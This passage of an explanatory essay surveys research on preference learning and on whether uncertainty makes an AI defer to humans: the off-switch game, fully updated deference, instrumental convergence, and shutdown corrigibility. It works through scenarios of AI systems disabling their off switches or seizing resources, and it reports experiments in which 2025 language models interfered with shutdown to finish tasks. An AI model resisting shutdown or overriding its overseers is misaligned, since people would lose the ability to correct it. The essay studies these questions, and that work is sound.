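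Comparing amounts across people is harder, because a rich person may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This is the equal-variance method that MacAskill and colleagues favour for moral theories, and it has the same drawback of assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the Pell Grant example, it could remove the difference that the developer needs to know about. According to Halpern and colleagues, response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, and a system can record them without asking anything extra.

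### Comparisons that look the same to the model

A rate of 60 per cent may also be an average over different kinds of comparison. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer 90 per cent of the time for simple questions and 30 per cent of the time for medical ones. A reward model that does not distinguish the two kinds, and is trained on equal numbers of each, will predict 60 per cent for both.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse this problem. A typical reward model first converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then calculates a score from it. Dong and colleagues assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with her own scores, which can differ from other people's in any way. They compare the reward model's prediction error with that of an ideal predictor that knows the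 true rate for every pair. The extra error is the sum of two parts:

- **Embedding loss** is the error from treating different comparisons as the same.
- **Agreement cost** is the error that remains because a single set of scores cannot match the average rates for the comparisons the model can distinguish.

The sum is exact because the model must make the same prediction for all comparisons that give it the same input. Its fit therefore depends only on their average preference rate, and variation around that average adds a separate loss.

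One example has three responses, x, y and z, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. To match these rates, the score would have to fall by ln 2 at every step around the cycle, which is impossible. A coarse representation that cannot distinguish x from z hides the cycle, because y then wins half its comparisons with the other two on average. Equal scores fit that average perfectly, so all the error is embedding loss. With a finer representation that distinguishes all three responses, all the error is agreement cost.

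The main theorem gives a minimum for the extra error if the model's predictions are no more extreme than the average rates allow. One part of this minimum shrinks or stays the same as the representation becomes more detailed. The other part depends on how often three responses form a clear circle, and under a further assumption its lower bound does not fall as detail is added. The proof uses the fact that score differences around any circle must add up to zero. If the differences needed to match the rates do not, at least one prediction must be wrong.

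Adding detail to a representation cannot make the best achievable fit worse if it keeps all the features of the coarser one, unless something else restricts the scores. A model can ignore the new features and produce the same scores as before. Dong and colleagues conclude that very coarse and very detailed representations can both be worse than something in between, but in their own example, the best achievable total error is the same for both representations.

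The experiments used artificial data and real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representations grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. This is a useful warning about training in practice, but the additional detail cannot be the only cause. Limits on the scores, the data or the training process must also contribute.

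### Answers with no preference behind them

All of these models assume that people's answers reflect some stable attitude, even if it is only indifference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often false. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training language models on people's preferences.) They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

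Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes" from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and errors caused by the survey. A constructed preference contains some information, whereas a non-attitude contains none, because a constructed preference reflects a consideration that the person cares about.

People sometimes rated similar items inconsistently in two datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same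 request worded differently.

The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated identical responses inconsistently. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as survey errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also relied on judgement about whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

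In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

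Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain the annotators' inconsistency, because it also occurred among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. They also argue that adding noise parameters to a statistical model would not be enough, because non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. They admit that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

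Filtering can also change a preference rate without making it easier to interpret. Suppose the developer asks everyone about a and b twice, and keeps only the people who give the same answer both times. If each person's two answers are independent, the rate for a stays at 60 per cent in the firm split. It rises to 67 per cent in the mostly indifferent population, where half of the indifferent people repeat their answer by chance. Among the noisy judges, it rises to 69 per cent, even though they all had the same preference.

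## Whether uncertainty about its objective makes an AI system defer to people

An AI system that learns its objective from people's answers will usually remain unsure about parts of it. Some researchers see this as an advantage, because a system that might be wrong about its objective has a reason to let people stop it. Eckersley ends his paper with two conjectures along these lines:

- **Totalitarian convergence.** Powerful agents whose objective functions are mathematically certain, monotonically increasing and open-ended will adopt sub-goals of disabling or disempowering other agents, in all or almost all cases.
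- **Pluralistic non-convergence.** Powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not adopt such sub-goals, unless the other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has an open-ended, increasing objective, because one more is always better. The words "almost all" allow for objectives carefully tuned to preserve all other agents, though Eckersley doubts that this is possible. Nick Bostrom argues that limited goals are dangerous too, since an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop checking its count. Eckersley thinks developers could probably prevent this by adding a small penalty for extra actions.

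Eckersley's reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. People, companies and governments are likely to oppose almost any very specific objective, so an agent that pursues one may benefit from taking away their power to interfere. He thinks an agent that doubts its objective is much more likely to tolerate others. He sees the same pattern in politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

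### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest formal support for the second conjecture. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how good the action is. Switching off is worth 0.

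Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone and waiting for her decision.

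Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot loses nothing by learning about the action from her decision, and such information cannot make a rational agent's choice worse on average.

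The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and human error can reverse it.

| Probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, waiting is worth 10 × (p − e) and acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1). When p is above 0.5, waiting is better only if e is below 1 − p, so the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would by acting alone. A larger loss from bad actions can change this. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, acting at p = 0.99 would be worth 8.9, while waiting for the person who errs 5 per cent of the time would be worth 9.355.

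Uncertainty alone has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. In the first example, it would treat the action as worth 2 and go ahead. This is a problem for Eckersley's conjectures as worded. The second predicts that an agent unsure between several open-ended objectives will usually leave people alone, even if it can't learn more. The first predicts that an agent certain of the average will disempower them, yet the two agents behave identically. The second conjecture therefore needs the further condition that the agent treats what people do as evidence about its objective.

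### How much error is too much

The paper also gives a formula for people who make mistakes. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

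For example, let μ be 2, and suppose the person misjudges the action's value by a normally distributed error. If the robot's standard deviation is 4 and her error's is 3, waiting gains about 0.49. If the two figures are swapped, waiting loses about 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell a fault from normal driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

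In the paper's calculations, the robot helps the person most when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the paper models an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, which is not how real people make mistakes.

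### Learning from the person's choices

Benavoli and colleagues also model how the robot forms its beliefs. They treat the problem as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here, the person sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the list to estimate a probability distribution over her utility function, then compares a new option with the status quo. It can implement the new option, do nothing or defer to her.

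| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot unsure of her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Person always picks the better option | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person makes random errors | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected value is at least as high as the alternatives' |

When a person makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer to her. The proof assumes that the robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, that she has a single utility function, and that both players know the starting probabilities and how large her errors tend to be. It also assumes that she communicates her choices honestly and loses nothing by doing so. The honesty assumption is mild, because she has little reason to mislead a robot that acts only in her interest.

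The assumption about the penalty for asking matters more. If there is any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. An unsure robot defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. In the earlier example with a probability of 0.99, the benefit was 0.1, so any larger penalty would make the robot act alone. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise the robot for asking. But some penalties reflect real harm. If a patient is bleeding, a robot that treats delay as harmless has the wrong objective.

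The assumption that the person has a single utility function also matters. Someone who is torn between objectives but has to choose can appear to be making random errors, which weakens the robot's reason to defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, giving each robot 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. Three methods that kept a probability distribution, approximated to different degrees, led to similar decisions. The researchers therefore advise against building such a robot on a model that outputs only point estimates, such as a standard neural network. An earlier version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), leaves open what happens when the person and the robot interact repeatedly.

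### Fully updated deference

Over repeated interactions, each answer the robot receives reduces the uncertainty that gives it a reason to defer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this problem as a reply to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began.

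Suppose the robot again starts with a probability of 0.6 that an action is good, and asks a person who is right 95 per cent of the time. Her approval raises the odds that it is good from 1.5:1 to 28.5:1, a probability of about 0.97. The robot could ask again before repeating the action. If she objected this time, and her errors were independent, the objection would cancel out the approval and the probability would fall back to 0.6. Acting would still have an expected value of 2, so after one approval, her veto could only stop the robot from doing something it still expects to be worthwhile.

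The robot may not need to ask her. If it could work out her wishes from her messages and medical records with a 1 per cent error rate, disabling the switch and then deciding for itself would be worth 5.9 in the original example, compared with 5.5 for waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then choose.

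A defender of the approach can answer that the robot is right to stop deferring in both cases, since it has learned what the person wants and switching it off would only prevent her from getting it. Once she has approved, she is better off on average if the robot acts without asking again (about 9.3, compared with 9.2 if it asks).

An AI system that is uncertain about its objective may still not defer to people if it has learned incorrectly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but if it gives zero probability to people not wanting paperclips, no objection to paperclips will change its plan. People most need an off switch when developers have made a mistake like this, but the same mistake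 removes the system's reason to let them use it.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how well systems will learn values. The robot's growing confidence will usually be justified if its initial distribution includes the true objective and it interprets people's behaviour correctly. Otherwise, more data may only make it more confident in a wrong objective.

### Doubts that a veto cannot settle

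The uncertainty Eckersley describes may last longer than that of the robot in the off-switch game, because part of it, like Susan's doubt about the chimpanzee, would remain even if the system knew exactly what people want. But the robot's deference depends on the person knowing something the robot doesn't.

Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 that a policy leading to a huge population of barely good lives is better than one leading to a small population of excellent lives, and the stakes are again +10 and −10. If its supervisor has read the same arguments and her verdict is no better than a coin flip, waiting for her verdict is worth 1 and acting without it is worth 2. Doubt about what people want gives the system a reason to defer, but this doubt fades as the system learns. The system may remain unsure about what is right, but that gives it a reason to defer only if people judge value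 better than it does.

The system might leave the decision to people for another reason, such as a belief that they have a right to make it. It would then defer because of what its objectives contain, and it could do so without any uncertainty.

### What the robot thinks a veto means

Deference also depends on how the robot interprets human behaviour. A robot convinced that a patient wants to live as long as possible may attribute her refusal of surgery to fear and conclude that she would later be grateful for the operation. A robot less sure of its interpretation would take the refusal as evidence that she has other priorities.

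*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot may avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person if both have only partial information. Suppose a drug is worth +10 to a patient without an allergy and −30 to a patient with one. A doctor who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of an allergy expects a value of −2 and vetoes the drug. The robot has seen a negative allergy test. If it can't show her the result, and she can't infer it from the robot's proposal, waiting for her decision is worth 0 and giving the drug without asking her is worth 10.

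*The Veto Variable* (2026) states that an agent will defer to people only if its uncertainty about its objective is well calibrated and it regards their interventions as rational enough to be informative. The paper also discusses Milli and colleagues' result that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do more for them than one that follows every instruction. This result is welcome if the purpose of deference is to make the agent helpful. It counts against the approach if the purpose is to keep people in control while they are unsure whether the agent has understood them, because the agent itself judges when their instructions are mistaken.

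### Resources that serve many goals

Another objection is that an agent unsure of its objective can still benefit from things that help with most of the candidates, such as money, computing power and information. Suppose that taking control of a country's electricity supply would let the agent score 5 points higher under every objective it considers possible. The expected gain is then 5 points, whatever its credences are. Taking control also ranks above not taking control under a partial ordering that ranks one option above another only when it is better under every candidate objective.

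The answer changes if at least one candidate objective counts taking control as a serious wrong. If one objective puts the loss at 50 and the rest still put the gain at 5, the agent should leave the electricity supply alone when its credence in that objective is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Uncertainty helps here because the agent gives some weight to an objective that protects people, and it would not help if none of the candidates did.

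Uncertainty can even make resources more attractive. Suppose an agent thinks two objectives are equally likely and must build a factory suited to one of them, which is worth 10 if that objective is correct and nothing otherwise. If it builds now, it can expect 5. If it holds flexible resources until it learns which objective is correct, it can expect 10. An agent certain of its objective would get 10 whether it built now or later, so it would have no reason to wait.

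Eckersley's second conjecture makes an exception for agents that threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception may be broad enough to include anyone who can switch off a machine, since that person can stop it from achieving almost any goal it might have. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The off-switch game avoids this problem only because the robot expects the person to press the switch when its plan is bad.

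### Whether most goals lead to the same means

The first conjecture has critics too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), distinguishes the claim that power and resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail.

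To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how much the agent wants it. These numbers all have the same expected value, vary symmetrically around it and are independent of one another. In any choice between two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If the options were to disempower humanity or to leave it alone, the agent would prefer disempowerment with probability 0.5, which is far from "almost all cases".

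With three or more options, the probabilities can be uneven. If the random numbers are normally distributed, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. In one example with three options, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that preserve the agent's desires and towards acts that lead to more choices later.

Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three. If the agent's desires for the four outcomes are random, its favourite is on the second path with probability 3/4. An agent that people have switched off has no further choices, so this bias towards having more choices could sometimes favour resisting shutdown. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that the results "at best weakly support" the view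 that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals either.

Gallow's results weaken the general argument behind Eckersley's first conjecture but don't refute the conjecture, which covers only powerful agents with open-ended, increasing objectives. Random desires rarely have that structure. An agent that always wants more paperclips has a use for extra steel, while an agent that assigns an unrelated number to every possible arrangement of the world may not. Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument, but allows that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it.

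These results do not cover the second conjecture. The random distribution in Gallow's model represents our uncertainty about the agent's desires, while the agent knows exactly what it wants.

### Deference by other means

Some researchers have tried to make a system accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to adjust a utility function so that an agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. At best, the agent became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it had no reason to keep the switch working.

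Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses task performance only to break ties. But this can lead to fanaticism. If the agent also ranks options by their probability of obedience before considering the task, even a one-in-a-billion increase in its chance of obeying a future command outweighs any gain in task performance, so it might spend all its time checking that the shutdown button works.

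They also cite experiments in which language models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence. These experiments show that capable models do not always defer, but they do not show whether the models resisted because they were certain of an objective.

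A system can also represent uncertainty about values explicitly and let the institution that uses it set the rules for when it defers to people. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a system that simulates each possible policy many times, drawing both the state of the world and the weights on different values from probability distributions. The system then estimates how often the policy breaks a constraint and how bad its worst outcomes are. It can choose only policies that stay within the institution's limits, and it can refer a decision to a person when the risk is too high.

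In the hospital example, surgery ranked above palliative care at 48 per cent of the values from £2,000 to £5,000 for a year of life. If such a system drew evenly from these values and the hospital allowed at most a 10 per cent chance of recommending the worse treatment, the system would refer the choice to a doctor, even if she was no better than the system at making it. Under Duffey's design, the limit determines when the system defers, regardless of what it expects to learn by asking.
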